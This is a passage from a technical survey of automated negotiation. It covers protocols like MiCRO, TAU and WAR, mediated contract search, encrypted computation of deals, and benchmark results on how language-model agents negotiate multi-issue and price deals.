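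In 2025, David Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Javier Larrosa published a version of MiCRO for more than two agents. In this version, an agent makes a new offer only if every opponent has made at least as many new offers as it has. If it matched the most active opponent instead, two MiCRO agents could concede to each other while a third agent conceded nothing and benefited.

This rule can cause a deadlock in which one agent keeps accepting an old offer, a third agent keeps rejecting it, and nobody proposes anything new. To prevent this, the researchers count accepting an offer as proposing it.

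They ran this version of MiCRO against the winners of 2015, 2017 and 2018 in ten scenarios with three agents each. It averaged 0.814, compared with 0.805 for AgreeableAgent2018, 0.796 for PonPoko and 0.758 for Atlas3. The researchers caution that the lead over AgreeableAgent2018 may not be statistically significant. MiCRO reached agreement in 92.6 per cent of its negotiations and Atlas3 in 99 per cent.

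When three MiCRO agents negotiated together, each got a utility of 0.837, and none would have gained by switching to another of the four strategies. But against one MiCRO and one PonPoko opponent, MiCRO was the worst of the four choices, with a utility of 0.631. The experiments measured utilities and agreement rates, not distances from the Pareto frontier, so they don't show whether the three-agent deals were Pareto optimal.

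### Very long lists

In the electricity scenario, which has 390,625 offers, the two lists first meet after 66,489 steps, according to the 2024 paper. On de Jonge's laptop, two MiCRO agents always reached a deal in that scenario within 80 seconds, which implies at least 1,660 offers per second. The agents would send about 316 kilobytes, roughly six times the minimum Segal calculated for proving that a deal in a scenario of this size is weakly Pareto optimal.

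Baarslag and colleagues proposed a minimum delay between offers to make the competition more realistic. At one offer per second, the same negotiation would take 37 hours, and people could not negotiate this way at all.

Even computers cannot work through the lists in the scenarios with 10⁵⁰ offers. An agent can generate its next-best offer without storing the whole list, but it still has to go through the offers one by one. Even if the agents reached a common offer a billionth of the way down their lists, that would take 10⁴¹ steps. They could skip offers, but then the proof fails, because they may skip the offer that both would have preferred.

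### A protocol designed for lists

MiCRO works within the alternating offers protocol. Mohammad argues for changing the protocol instead, as auction designers did when they found that bidders in a second-price auction do best to bid honestly. In a framework from 2023 called generalized bargaining protocols, every offer still comes from one of the agents and any agent can leave at any time. The designer chooses which offers an agent may make at each point, which ones count as tentative agreements, and when the negotiation ends. Alternating offers is one protocol of this type. Another is TAU, short for "Tentative Agreements Unique Offers", which has two special rules:

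1. An agent may repeat an offer, but it must then repeat the same offer for the rest of the negotiation.
2. The agents have a deal only when each of them has both proposed an offer and accepted it from the other side.

The first rule stops agents from stalling by repeating offers. The second lets an agent propose an offer it doesn't want without risk, because it can still refuse that offer when the other side proposes it.

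Mohammad pairs this protocol with a strategy called WAR, for "Wasting Accepting Rational". The agent first proposes all the offers that are worse for it than no agreement, in random order, and then the rest from best to worst. Throughout, it accepts any offer that is better for it than no agreement.

Suppose the buyer and the seller both have reservation values of 0.3. Each then has three offers to waste and six to work through. After three wasted steps, they go down their lists as before and agree on early/short at the sixth step.

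The wasted offers affect the outcome when the reservation values are unequal. An offer with three acceptable offers below it on an agent's list always comes three steps before the end, however many offers the agent wasted first. The two sides therefore settle on the offer that keeps both as many places as possible above failure. Mohammad describes this as a rank-based version of fairness in the sense of Kalai, whose bargaining solution equalises the two sides' gains in utility.

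WAR also finds the deal that MiCRO missed. A buyer whose reservation value is 0.85 wastes seven offers, then proposes early/long at the eighth step and early/middle at the ninth. The seller, whose reservation value is still 0.3, also reaches early/middle at the ninth step, so they agree on it.

Mohammad states that two WAR agents always find a deal if an acceptable one exists and that the deal is Pareto optimal, but only sketches the argument. The strategies also form a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, meaning that neither agent expects to gain by switching strategies, given what it believes. The result covers two agents with a finite list of offers and no information about each other. It excludes scenarios in which only one agent is indifferent between the final deal and some other offer. In the example with three delivery days, WAR could end on Tuesday just as MiCRO did.

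WAR's equilibrium result depends heavily on the assumption that agents have no information about each other's preferences. In a price negotiation, WAR agents meet halfway between the buyer's limit and the seller's. The Chatterjee–Samuelson game has the same outcome if both sides name their true values, but in that game each side has a reason not to. A buyer could pretend to have a lower limit by treating some acceptable prices as waste and refusing them when the seller proposes them. Two WAR agents complete every worthwhile sale without a subsidy, so by the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, WAR can't be an equilibrium on a fine price scale if the agents know how each other's limits are distributed.

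A buyer with a reservation value of 0.3 that knew the seller's ranking and limit could gain from the same trick in the contract example by behaving as if its own limit were 0.85, refusing early/short, and waiting for early/middle. But if the seller's limit turned out to be 0.5 instead of 0.3, the buyer would have given up early/short for middle/middle at best. An agent that knows nothing about the other side has no basis for taking that risk, but companies that buy from the same suppliers every month usually know something about them.

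According to Mohammad, WAR under the TAU protocol is fairer and faster in practice than the best strategies for alternating offers, and its one disadvantage is that agents reveal more about their preferences. In the contract example with both limits at 0.3, the buyer sees six of the seller's offers before they reach a deal. The buyer accepts middle/long, early/long, middle/short and early/short, and refuses late/long and late/short. A refusal under WAR shows that the buyer would rather have no contract at all, whereas under alternating offers it shows only that the offer falls short of what the buyer wants at that moment. After one negotiation, the seller therefore knows roughly where the buyer's limit lies and can use that in the next one.

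## Mediators and encrypted computation

WAR agents reveal their limits to each other. If agents report their utilities to a mediator instead, only the mediator learns their limits, and it can compare both columns. When the buyer and the seller are about to sign middle/middle, it can point out that both would prefer early/short.

### Improving a deal after it is signed

Raiffa (1985), in *Post-settlement settlements*, proposed looking for joint gains after the parties have reached an agreement. Weiss, in *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?*, describes how the parties ask each other, before carrying out the agreement, whether they can improve it for both sides. The signed deal stays in force unless both prefer the new one, so neither can lose.

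In effect, the signed deal sets each side's reservation value, which also limits what an agent can gain by lying. After middle/middle, the buyer can't get early/middle by pretending to care about the warranty, because the seller would refuse anything worth less than 0.5. The only improvement is early/short. If the agents had signed late/long, four offers would be better for both, so they would again have something to bargain over. An agent that expects a second round may also bargain harder in the first, because the first deal sets its minimum for the second.

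People seldom take the opportunity to improve a deal after signing it. Cray and Kersten (1999), in *Negotiating Inefficient Compromises*, analysed 605 two-party negotiations and found that only 20.8 per cent of the negotiators with a dominated deal went on to the phase for improving it. Kersten also describes experiments in which students saw a Pareto-optimal deal and still didn't want to give up their own dominated one. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Countering Negotiation Power Asymmetries by Using the Adjusted Winner Algorithm* (2023), a neutral procedure applied after the negotiation found options that were better for both parties, and the more powerful party was likely to benefit most. The designer of a software agent can avoid the students' reluctance by programming the agent to accept any deal worth more than the signed one.

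### One draft, many votes

A mediator can also help before the parties reach a deal, without seeing anyone's utilities. In the single-text procedure, the parties react to one draft from the mediator instead of making their own offers. Roger Fisher devised the method, and President Jimmy Carter used it at Camp David in 1978 to broker the peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, according to Simmons's *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text*.

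Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003), in *Negotiating Complex Contracts*, turned it into a procedure for software:

1. The mediator proposes a complete contract, chosen at random.
2. Each agent votes to accept or reject it.
3. If both accept, the mediator changes one issue at random and puts the new draft to a vote.
4. If either rejects, the mediator goes back to the last draft that both accepted and tries a different change.
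5. After a fixed number of drafts, the last one that both accepted is the deal.

An agent only has to compare two contracts at a time, which it can do even when the issues interact. Klein and colleagues give the example of a couch whose value depends on whether it matches the chair the buyer plans to get with it. With such preferences, an agent may find it hard to identify its own favourite contract, let alone the other side's.

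### Why agents that accept only improvements get stuck

Klein and colleagues call an agent a hill-climber if it accepts a draft only when the draft is better for it than the last one both accepted. Hill-climbers never end up worse off than they started, but they may gain little. Suppose the first draft for the nine-offer contract is late/long, worth 0.2 to each side. An earlier delivery date helps the buyer and hurts the seller, and a shorter warranty does the opposite, so any change to a single issue makes one side worse off, and that side rejects it. If drafts change only one issue at a time, the negotiation ends on late/long. Four offers dominate it, but they all differ from it on both issues.

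Interacting issues create a similar obstacle within one agent's own preferences. Adding the couch or the chair alone may make the contract worse even though adding both would improve it, so a hill-climber rejects the first step toward the better contract.

Klein and colleagues tested this on contracts with 100 optional clauses, which allow 2¹⁰⁰ or about 10³⁰ combinations. The utility of a contract was

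U = Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ·Sᵢ·Sⱼ

where Sᵢ is 1 if the contract includes clause i and 0 if it doesn't, and Hᵢⱼ is a random number between −1 and 1 for each pair of clauses. Each agent had its own table H. In a typical run with two hill-climbers, the mediator found only two drafts that both agents preferred to the one before.

The alternative is an agent that sometimes accepts a worse draft. It uses simulated annealing, the search method that AgentM used in the 2014 competition. If a draft would cost the agent a utility of L, it accepts with probability

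min(1, e^(−L/T))

as Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003), in *Protocols for Negotiating Complex Contracts*, give the rule. The "temperature" T falls over time. When L equals T, the agent accepts 37 per cent of the time, and near the end it accepts almost no losses and behaves like a hill-climber. The table shows each agent's utility as a share of the best it could have got, and the total as a share of the highest possible total:

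| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hill-climbers | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Hill-climber (1) and annealer (2) | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Two annealers | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The choice between annealing and hill-climbing is a prisoner's dilemma. Two annealers do better than two hill-climbers, but each agent does better by hill-climbing, whatever the other does. Against an annealer, a hill-climber gets 0.99 and an annealer gets 0.84. Against a hill-climber, a hill-climber gets 0.73 and an annealer gets 0.51.

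An annealer could protect itself by switching to hill-climbing when its partner turns down too many drafts. But in the experiments, annealers and hill-climbers became easy to tell apart only after several hundred drafts, and the agents had reached 40 to 60 per cent of the final total utility within the first 100. Starting at a low temperature also protected the annealer, but total utility was then only slightly higher than with two hill-climbers.

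### Letting the mediator take the risk

Klein and colleagues solved the dilemma by moving the annealing into the mediator. The agents vote as hill-climbers, and the mediator sometimes continues from a draft that one or both rejected, but does so less often as time passes. Plain yes-or-no votes gave disappointing results, so each agent also marks its vote as strong or weak. A strong accept counts as 1, a weak accept as 0, a weak reject as −1 and a strong reject as −2. The mediator adds the two votes and adopts the draft if the sum is at least 0, which lets a strong accept override a weak reject.

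These votes are enough to move the contract off late/long, where it was stuck. Suppose the agents treat a change of 0.1 in utility as weak and one of 0.4 as strong. If the mediator proposes middle/long, the buyer gains 0.4 and the seller loses 0.1, so the votes add up to 0 and the mediator adopts the draft. Early/long passes in the same way. The mediator then shortens the warranty in two steps, with the seller's strong accepts overriding the buyer's weak rejects, and arrives at early/short. Any further change to a single issue lowers one side's utility by at least 0.4 and raises the other's by at most 0.2, so the votes add up to less than 0.

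With 100 clauses, the method reached about 99 per cent of the highest possible total, although each agent sent only two bits of information per draft. But an agent can exaggerate by marking all its votes as strong, and this brought the dilemma back. Limiting the number of strong votes did not help, because an exaggerator could save them for the end and then drag the contract its way. What worked was a running balance. The mediator counted how often it had overridden each agent, and never let one agent get more than three overrides ahead of the other:

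| | Simple mediator | Mediator with running balance |
|---|---|---|
| Both truthful | 0.84 each | 0.84 each |
| One exaggerates | exaggerator 0.93, other 0.66 | exaggerator 0.78, other 0.81 |
| Both exaggerate | 0.81 each | 0.79 each |

With the running balance, honesty is the better choice whatever the other agent does. Klein and colleagues compare overrides to tokens, which a truthful agent uses on drafts that help it a lot and an exaggerator wastes on small gains.

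The result held when the exaggerator lied all the time, at random, or only near the end. Klein and colleagues have not proved that it holds for every lie, and they leave a proof to future work.

Their figures also measure total utility, not whether a deal is dominated. But if a deal has 98 per cent of the highest possible total, an offer that dominates it can add at most the other 2 per cent. The bigger doubt is whether the search would do as well on other contracts. The contracts tested were fairly easy, since a simple uphill search by one agent alone reached about 97 per cent of what a more thorough search found. Klein and colleagues expect contracts with interactions among three or more clauses to be harder.

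### Giving the mediator the utilities

In *Searching for Joint Gains in Automated Negotiations*, Vo and Padgham (2007) have the mediator do the calculation. They assume that the issues are independent and deal first with the discrete ones, such as a choice among three delivery dates. Each agent gives the mediator its utility function for these issues, and the mediator picks the combination with the highest sum of utilities, the highest product, or the highest utility for the worse-off agent. In the contract example, early/short is the best combination under all three rules.

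If the utilities are weighted sums, maximizing their total lets the mediator choose the best value for each issue separately. In the electricity negotiation, the mediator would compare 40 sums instead of 390,625.

Agents may also misreport their utilities to the mediator. Vo and Padgham show how easy this is with a single issue. One agent values options A, B, C and D at 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, and the other values them in the opposite order. Honest reports lead to B or C. If the first agent claims that A, B and C have zero utility, all three rules pick D. The agent doesn't need to know the other's preferences to do this.

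They state that, with several issues, truth-telling is an equilibrium if no single discrete issue matters more to an agent than all the others together. The contract does not meet this condition, because the buyer gives delivery a weight of 0.8 and warranty only 0.2, and the buyer's lie in the declaration game works. With two issues, the condition holds only if each agent weights them equally.

Vo and Padgham give no proof, and the condition isn't sufficient if one agent knows the other's preferences. Suppose two agents want opposite things on three issues with two options each:

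| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's true weights | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Seller's true weights | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Buyer's false weights | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Under the sum rule, the agent that reports the larger weight on an issue wins that issue. An honest buyer wins only the first issue, worth 0.41 to it. With the false weights it also wins the third, for a total of 0.70. The same lie works under the product rule. The deal is still Pareto optimal, but the seller gets 0.41 instead of 0.71. A buyer that could only guess at the seller's weights would risk losing the first issue by understating its weight, so the theorem is more plausible for agents that know little about each other.

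For continuous issues, such as a price, the mediator starts from a compromise and improves it step by step. Each agent reports the direction in which its utility rises fastest. If the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart, the mediator moves in the direction halfway between them. Otherwise it moves along a path that keeps one agent's utility constant and raises the other's, trying to even out the gains over time. It stops when the directions are exactly opposite or it reaches an efficient point on the edge of the offer space. The final deal is weakly Pareto optimal if the agents' utility functions are smooth and concave.

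The size of the steps affects the outcome. In the finer version of the contract, the agents' directions at middle/middle are 118 degrees apart. If the mediator holds the buyer at 0.5 and goes as far as it can, the seller ends up with 0.875 and no joint gains remain. Moving halfway between the directions would lead straight to early/short, worth 0.8 to each. Vo and Padgham doubt that moving halfway is safe when the directions are so far apart, but a small enough step helps both agents at any angle below 180 degrees.

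### Secret marks on a tree of offers

The agents can also do the searching themselves. *An Efficient Protocol for Negotiation over Combinatorial Domains with Incomplete Information* describes a method for agents that may have no numerical utilities, only rules such as "I prefer Windows XP to Linux if the computer has an Intel processor".

A random draw puts the issues in order, and the values of the first issue become the branches of a tree. In each round, each agent secretly marks the branch that contains the best offer it can still get. Once both agents have marked the same branch, it splits into one branch for each value of the next issue. When both have marked the same complete offer, that offer becomes the provisional agreement. Each agent then lists any remaining offers that it likes as much as this one or can't compare with it, and the other agent may pick one of them instead.

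Each agent has to compare offers but never reports a preference. In experiments with 100 yes-or-no issues, an agent considered about 155 offers and made about 411 comparisons, and the negotiation took 30 seconds. With 25 issues of up to five values each, an agent considered 38 offers, but the comparisons were harder and the negotiation took five minutes.

The designers present a proof that the result is Pareto optimal if both agents follow the rules. The nine-offer contract is a counterexample:

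| Round | Buyer marks | Seller marks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | early | late | |
| 2 | middle | middle | middle splits |
| 3 | middle/long | middle/short | |
| 4 | middle/middle | early | early splits |
| 5 | early/long | early/short | |
| 6 | early/middle | middle/middle | agreement on middle/middle |

The proof assumes that both agents would have marked any better offer before this one. But the buyer marked middle/middle in round 4, when the early branch had not yet split and the buyer couldn't mark early/short. The final check doesn't help, because it covers only offers that an agent likes equally well or can't compare. Putting the warranty first leads to the same deal.

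The agents could repair the method by continuing to mark branches as long as either has an unmarked one that it prefers to the provisional deal, and switching to any offer they find that both prefer. In round 7, the buyer would mark early/short, which the seller has already marked. With this change, the final deal is at least weakly Pareto optimal, because if both agents preferred some other offer, both would eventually mark every branch leading to it.

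### Who can be trusted with the votes

Because the marks are secret, someone has to collect them and announce the matches, and the designers don't specify who. Any mediator could leak what it learns or favour one side. Vo and Padgham's mediator sees the agents' full utilities for the discrete issues. Klein and colleagues' mediator sees much less. In one of their runs, each agent sends it 5,000 bits over 2,500 drafts. These bits can't determine a utility function built from about 5,000 separate numbers, but they may well show which clauses the agent cares about.

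Klein and colleagues acknowledge that a biased mediator might ignore one side's votes more often than the other's, and that the running balance only limits this. They therefore designed a version without a mediator, in which one agent proposes a change to a single clause and the other votes on it. If the votes are negative, the agents roll dice that both can see to decide whether to adopt the draft anyway. Each agent starts with two tokens and must hand one over whenever it overrides the other. This version also reached 99 per cent of the highest total, in about 200 exchanges.

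Without a mediator, though, each agent sees the other's proposals and votes, as in the TAU protocol, which needs no third party. Cryptography can remove the need for a mediator without exposing the votes.

### Computing a deal without showing the inputs

Secure multiparty computation lets agents calculate a result together while each keeps its own input secret. An agent learns the result and whatever it can deduce from it, but nothing more. The computer scientist Andrew Yao introduced the idea in 1982 with the puzzle of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. For two agents, a standard method works as follows:

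1. The agents agree on a program, such as one that multiplies the two utilities of every offer and names the offer with the largest product. They write it as a circuit of simple operations on zeros and ones.
2. For every wire in the circuit, the buyer picks two random keys, one standing for 0 and one for 1. It encrypts the table of each operation so that a pair of input keys unlocks only the matching output key.
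3. The buyer sends the seller the encrypted tables and the keys for its own inputs. The seller fetches the keys for its inputs through a technique called oblivious transfer, which hides from the buyer which keys the seller took.
4. The seller works through the circuit without knowing whether any key stands for 0 or 1. The agents decode only the keys for the final answer.

The amount of communication depends mainly on the number of AND operations, each of which takes 32 bytes in a common version of the method. If the agents express utilities in thousandths, each offer takes about 250 AND operations, most of them for the multiplication. The nine-offer contract would then need about 70 kilobytes. The electricity negotiation would need between 3 and 4 gigabytes, which would take about half a minute to send on a gigabit connection. This amount is tens of thousands of times the minimum that Segal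 calculated for agents that don't hide anything.

As with a mediator, the sum rule takes far less work when utilities are weighted sums, because the agents can find the best value for each time slot separately. The whole electricity negotiation would take about 65 kilobytes of data. The result is Pareto optimal, although it depends on how the utilities are scaled and may fall below an agent's reservation value. With 10⁵⁰ offers and complex preferences, checking every offer is impossible with or without encryption.

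Related calculations have worked in practice. In January 2008, about 1,200 Danish farmers traded contracts to grow sugar beet in an auction. Three servers computed the result from encrypted bids in about half an hour. Starting in 2007, Ulrike Meyer, Susanne Wetzel and Sotiris Ioannidis published protocols for organisations that need a common security policy but want to keep their rankings of policies private. One of the rules in this work amounts to fallback bargaining. The Danish auction set only a price, and the policy protocols use ranked lists, so neither shows whether these methods would work for a large contract with complex preferences.

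The basic method assumes that both agents run the program as agreed. A dishonest buyer could encrypt a different circuit, for example one that outputs the seller's utilities. The seller can guard against this by asking for several encrypted copies and opening some of them to check, but this multiplies the computation required. The agent that learns the answer first could also stop without passing it on, so the agents may want to commit to the result in advance.

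### What the answer reveals, and why agents can still lie

Even with perfect encryption, the parties can learn about each other's preferences from the deal itself. If the program announced the winning product of 0.64, the buyer could divide it by its own utility of 0.8 to get the seller's utility. The program should therefore announce only the winning offer. Even then, if early/short wins on the product rule, a buyer who knows that the seller wants late delivery and a short warranty can infer that the seller's weight on delivery is at most two thirds, since middle/short would have won otherwise.

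This leak is small, but it grows if the agents repeat the calculation. A buyer that entered different weights every month could narrow down the seller's weight a little more each time. The buyer would have to sign some poor contracts to do this if the results were binding, but would lose nothing if they weren't.

Encryption also doesn't stop agents from misreporting, because the program takes whatever utilities they enter. If both tell the lies from the declaration game, the program returns late/long, worth 0.2 to each. Secrecy may make lies harder to discover, since nobody sees the inputs. It removes one reason for lying, the fear that the other side will use the information in later dealings. But an agent that wants a better price today has the same incentive to lie.

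An encrypted program can do the job of the private coordinator in Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof without the buyer and seller having to trust anyone, so it also can't complete every worthwhile trade in a sale that meets their assumptions.

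## How language-model agents perform

The agents in the earlier sections follow negotiating rules that their designers wrote. A language model works without such rules. Its user gives it a role, a list of preferences and the conversation so far, and it writes the next message. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart already uses agents of this kind to agree contracts with thousands of suppliers.

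Language models usually reach a deal, whereas the 2022 tournament agents failed to reach one in almost a fifth of their negotiations. But when language models negotiate over several issues, they often agree to a contract when a different one would have been better for both sides.

### Preferences in a prompt

In a typical experiment, described in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce (2026) had two language models negotiate the sale of a car. The deal had ten terms: the price, delivery date, down payment and trade-in value, and the car's model, colour, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories. A program drew each side's preference weights at random. Each language model received its own preferences as a list sorted into "critical", "important" and "flexible" items.

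On every turn, the model received the conversation, the latest offer and instructions, and replied with two or three sentences and the terms it proposed. At first, the instructions were to discuss what mattered to it. From turn 6 they were to propose a complete deal, and from turn 31 to accept any offer better than no deal.

An agent under the alternating offers protocol can reveal its preferences only through its offers, whereas a language model can write that it cares most about the warranty, or lie about it. But the model usually has no program to calculate what an offer is worth, so it has to judge a package of ten terms as it writes. The six non-numeric terms of the car sale allow 810 combinations, and the model writes down one without searching through the rest.

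A dominated deal can therefore have several causes. Suppose a buyer and a seller of the nine-offer contract sign middle/middle. The buyer may not have known that the seller cares mostly about the warranty, which is a failure of information. It may have known this but never considered early/short, which is a failure of search. Or it may have given the seller a shorter warranty without asking for earlier delivery in return, which is a failure of strategy. A researcher who looks only at the final deal can't tell which happened.

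### 160 tasks and a straight frontier

*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measures the shortfall with a benchmark called AgenticPay. Its 160 tasks cover online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rentals. Each setting appears in eight market structures, from one buyer and one seller to several of each, with five tasks per combination. The same model plays all the buyers and sellers. Each agent sees pictures and a description of the product and knows the monetary value of each term to its own side. The agents have 20 rounds to submit identical contracts.

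The utilities are

U_buyer = V − p + (value of the terms to the buyer)

U_seller = p − C + (value of the terms to the seller)

where p is the price, V is what the buyer would pay for the product alone and C is what it costs the seller. The price cancels when the two are added, so the total depends only on the other terms. Suppose a right to return the goods is worth 8 dollars to the buyer and costs the seller 3. Any contract without it is dominated, because the seller could add it and charge 5 dollars more, which would leave the buyer 3 dollars better off and the seller 2.

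Liu and colleagues divide both utilities by the highest possible total, Z, which gives each side a share r. A deal is on the frontier when the shares add up to 1, so the frontier is a straight line. They count a deal as reaching it if it comes within a tolerance of 0.05. Their headline score is

0.99^(t−1) × (20 + 80 × 4 × r_buyer × r_seller)

for a deal in round t. An even split of the full total in the first round scores 100, and a deal that gives one side nothing scores 20 at most.

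| Model | Score | Timed out | Average rounds | Average total, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 42.3 | 0.6% | 5.7 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.6 | 3.1% | 4.5 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.8 | 7.5% | 6.6 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 25.1 | 5.7% | 3.2 | 0.35 |
| InternVL3-38B | 22.9 | 8.2% | 3.2 | 0.29 |

The agents almost always reached a deal, but their deals averaged only 57 per cent (InternVL3) to 67 per cent (Gemini) of the possible total. Claude reached the Pareto frontier most often, in 21.2 per cent of its deals, compared with 14.5 per cent for GPT-5.4.

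Even fewer deals were both fair and on the frontier. Liu and colleagues call a deal fair if the product of the two sides' shares is at least 0.20, a generous standard that allows splits of up to about 72 to 28 on the frontier. Only 8.5 per cent of Claude's deals and 8.1 per cent of GPT-5.4's met both conditions, and no model exceeded 8.9 per cent. So Claude found more joint gains than GPT-5.4 but gave most of them to one side.

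Some agents also appear to have signed contracts they should have refused. Gemini's deals had an average total of 0.67 and hardly any of its tasks timed out, yet its average over all tasks was only 0.54. The overall average counts a deal as 0 if it leaves either side worse off than having no deal. Since a deal's total cannot exceed 1, at least about an eighth of Gemini's tasks must have ended with such a contract. The same calculation gives more than a fifth for InternVL3.

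In markets with several buyers or sellers, Z is the highest total that any pair could reach, so two agents may miss the frontier because a different partner would have been a better match, even if they couldn't improve their own contract. Only 40 of the 160 tasks have a single buyer and a single seller. But the choice of partner explains little of the loss, at least for Gemini, which averaged 0.58 in those 40 tasks and 0.52 in the rest.

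In AgenticPay, the search would be easy for an agent that knew both sides' values, because it could settle each term separately. But the agents don't know the other side's values, and AgenticPay instructs them to keep their own secret. The shortfall it measures could therefore come from missing information, poor search or poor bargaining.

### Telling the agents what the other side wants

Cosentino and colleagues tested the information explanation directly. They gave the buyer, the seller, both or neither a list of the other side's preferences, sorted into the same three tiers, along with advice on using it as leverage. Each case had 100 negotiations between two copies of Qwen3-235B. The table shows utilities scaled so that 0 is no deal and 1 is an agent's ideal contract:

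| Who saw the other side's preferences | Buyer | Seller | Total | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Informing only the seller led to a gain of 0.069 for the buyer and a loss of 0.044 for the seller. The buyer's gain is more than three standard errors, but the seller's loss is less than two and could be chance. With DeepSeek-R1 in place of Qwen, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016.

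Agents that were given the other side's preferences understood them. Cosentino and colleagues used another model to read the agents' reasoning and record what they believed about the other side. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers had identified more than 70 per cent of the seller's five most important preferences, including the direction of each. One informed buyer noted before its first message that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and annual service. Since that information was in its prompt, this tests reading more than inference, but uninformed agents also did better than chance.

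The agents failed to use what they knew to make good trades. For each turn, the researchers checked whether an agent had moved its offer towards what it thought the other side wanted, and whether the same move had gained it something on its own most important terms. A good trade does both. On turns when the agents conceded, their own gain was usually around zero or negative. When the two sides wanted different options for the car's model, interior, warranty or service plan, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 per cent of cases. Sellers that gave way on the model or the interior got a price within 1,000 dollars of what other sellers got.

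Classical agents with perfect opponent models also passed most of the benefit to the other side, but they did not go below their own target. A language model has no such target, so it may concede to the other side at its own expense.

#### The effect on efficiency

Whether information helps its owner is a separate question from whether it leads to better deals. In a second set of experiments, Cosentino and colleagues reported Pareto distances, averaged over the deals the agents reached. They also tested a "trade plan", described below:

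| | Qwen: Pareto distance | Qwen: no deal | DeepSeek: Pareto distance | DeepSeek: no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side informed | 0.084 | 5% | 0.109 | 8% |
| Neither informed, trade plan | 0.095 | 5% | 0.120 | 7% |
| Both informed | 0.053 | 13% | 0.074 | 11% |
| Both informed, trade plan | 0.058 | 20% | 0.066 | 13% |

Information about the opponent's preferences reduced the distance from the Pareto frontier by 37 per cent with Qwen and 32 per cent with DeepSeek. Both reductions exceeded three standard errors, so missing information causes some of the dominated deals. But about two thirds of the language models' shortfall remained, a far larger share than remained for the classical agents with perfect opponent models.

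Some of that remainder may come from missing information rather than poor search or strategy. The lists sorted terms into coarse tiers, so two terms in the same tier could have quite different weights. An agent that can't see the difference may miss a good trade, however well it searches. The study therefore gives an upper limit on how much search and strategy can explain, and a test with exact weights might find a larger effect of information.

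Failed negotiations also offset the gain. Each agent's reservation value was set at the worst contract in its range, so nearly any contract would have been better for both sides than none. If a failure counts as 0 for both sides, the average total fell from 1.05 to 1.01 when Qwen agents received the lists and rose from 0.98 to 1.00 when DeepSeek agents did. The failure rates are noisy, though. With neither side informed, Qwen agents failed in 13 per cent of negotiations in the first set of experiments and 5 per cent in the second.

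#### Opening prices

In the 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found something similar with four small GPT models that negotiated the price of a house. The seller would accept no less than 225,000 dollars, and the buyer would pay no more than 235,000. People settled at about 230,000, but GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at 225,000, the buyer model's opening price. In most cases, the models' opening prices also did not depend on which side had the stronger alternative or more time.

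Anchoring of this kind does not reduce efficiency when the agents negotiate only a price, but it can in the car sale. When both utilities are weighted sums and the agents weigh the terms in different proportions, a Pareto-optimal deal can have at most one numerical term strictly inside its range. If the price and the delivery date were both in the middle, for example, both agents could gain by trading one against the other until one of the terms reached its limit. So if the opening offer pulls the price towards the middle, the deal can be Pareto-optimal only if the delivery date, the down payment and the trade-in value are each at one end of their range.

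#### Forcing the agents to trade

The trade-plan experiment tested whether pushing agents to trade one term for another would improve their deals. Before every offer, each agent had to fill in a template naming a term to concede, a term to demand in return and the resulting package. As the table shows, the plans did not bring deals measurably closer to the frontier, and informed Qwen agents failed more often with them.

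In one negotiation, the buyer offered a down payment of 15 per cent in return for a trade-in value of 7,000 dollars. The seller planned to add the accessories and lower the trade-in value back to 5,000 dollars. Each proposal was a sensible exchange, but the seller's undid the buyer's. The template makes an agent think about one swap at a time, whereas the agents needed to agree on a whole package. The experiment therefore rules out the explanation that the models don't think of trading, but it doesn't show whether they fail to find the right package or fail to reach agreement on it.

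### Price haggling against a scripted opponent

Researchers can more cleanly separate what an agent knows from how it uses that knowledge if its opponent follows a known program. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, did this with TERMS-Bench, in which 13 models haggled over a price with a simulated buyer or seller. The simulator's offers and acceptances depend on a hidden price limit, a degree of urgency and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). Another model only puts the simulator's decisions into words. Each of the 13 models played the same 1,800 negotiations, a third of which had no price acceptable to both sides.

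Since price was the only issue, value could be lost only if the two sides failed to reach a possible deal. Twelve of the 13 models reached a deal in 95 to 99.9 per cent of the cases where one was possible. The exception, the much older GPT-4o-mini, did so in 52 per cent. When no deal was possible, the models almost never made one. These results don't contradict the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which assumes that both sides bargain in their own interest, because the simulator mostly conceded towards its limit according to a fixed formula.

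The models differed far more in how much of the gain they won for themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 got 69 per cent of it, slightly more than the newer Claude Opus 4.7, which got 66. GPT-5.5 got 61 per cent and GPT-5.4 got 53. A simple program that conceded 30 per cent of the remaining distance in every offer got 39 per cent.

To find out why the models fell short, Zhang and colleagues calculated the best possible strategy against the simulator and then helped the models in two stages. In the first, the model received the exact probabilities of the simulator's hidden traits, given everything it had seen so far. In the second, it received the traits themselves. The gap between a model and the best strategy then splits into three parts:

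(best − unaided) = (with probabilities − unaided) + (with traits − with probabilities) + (best − with traits)

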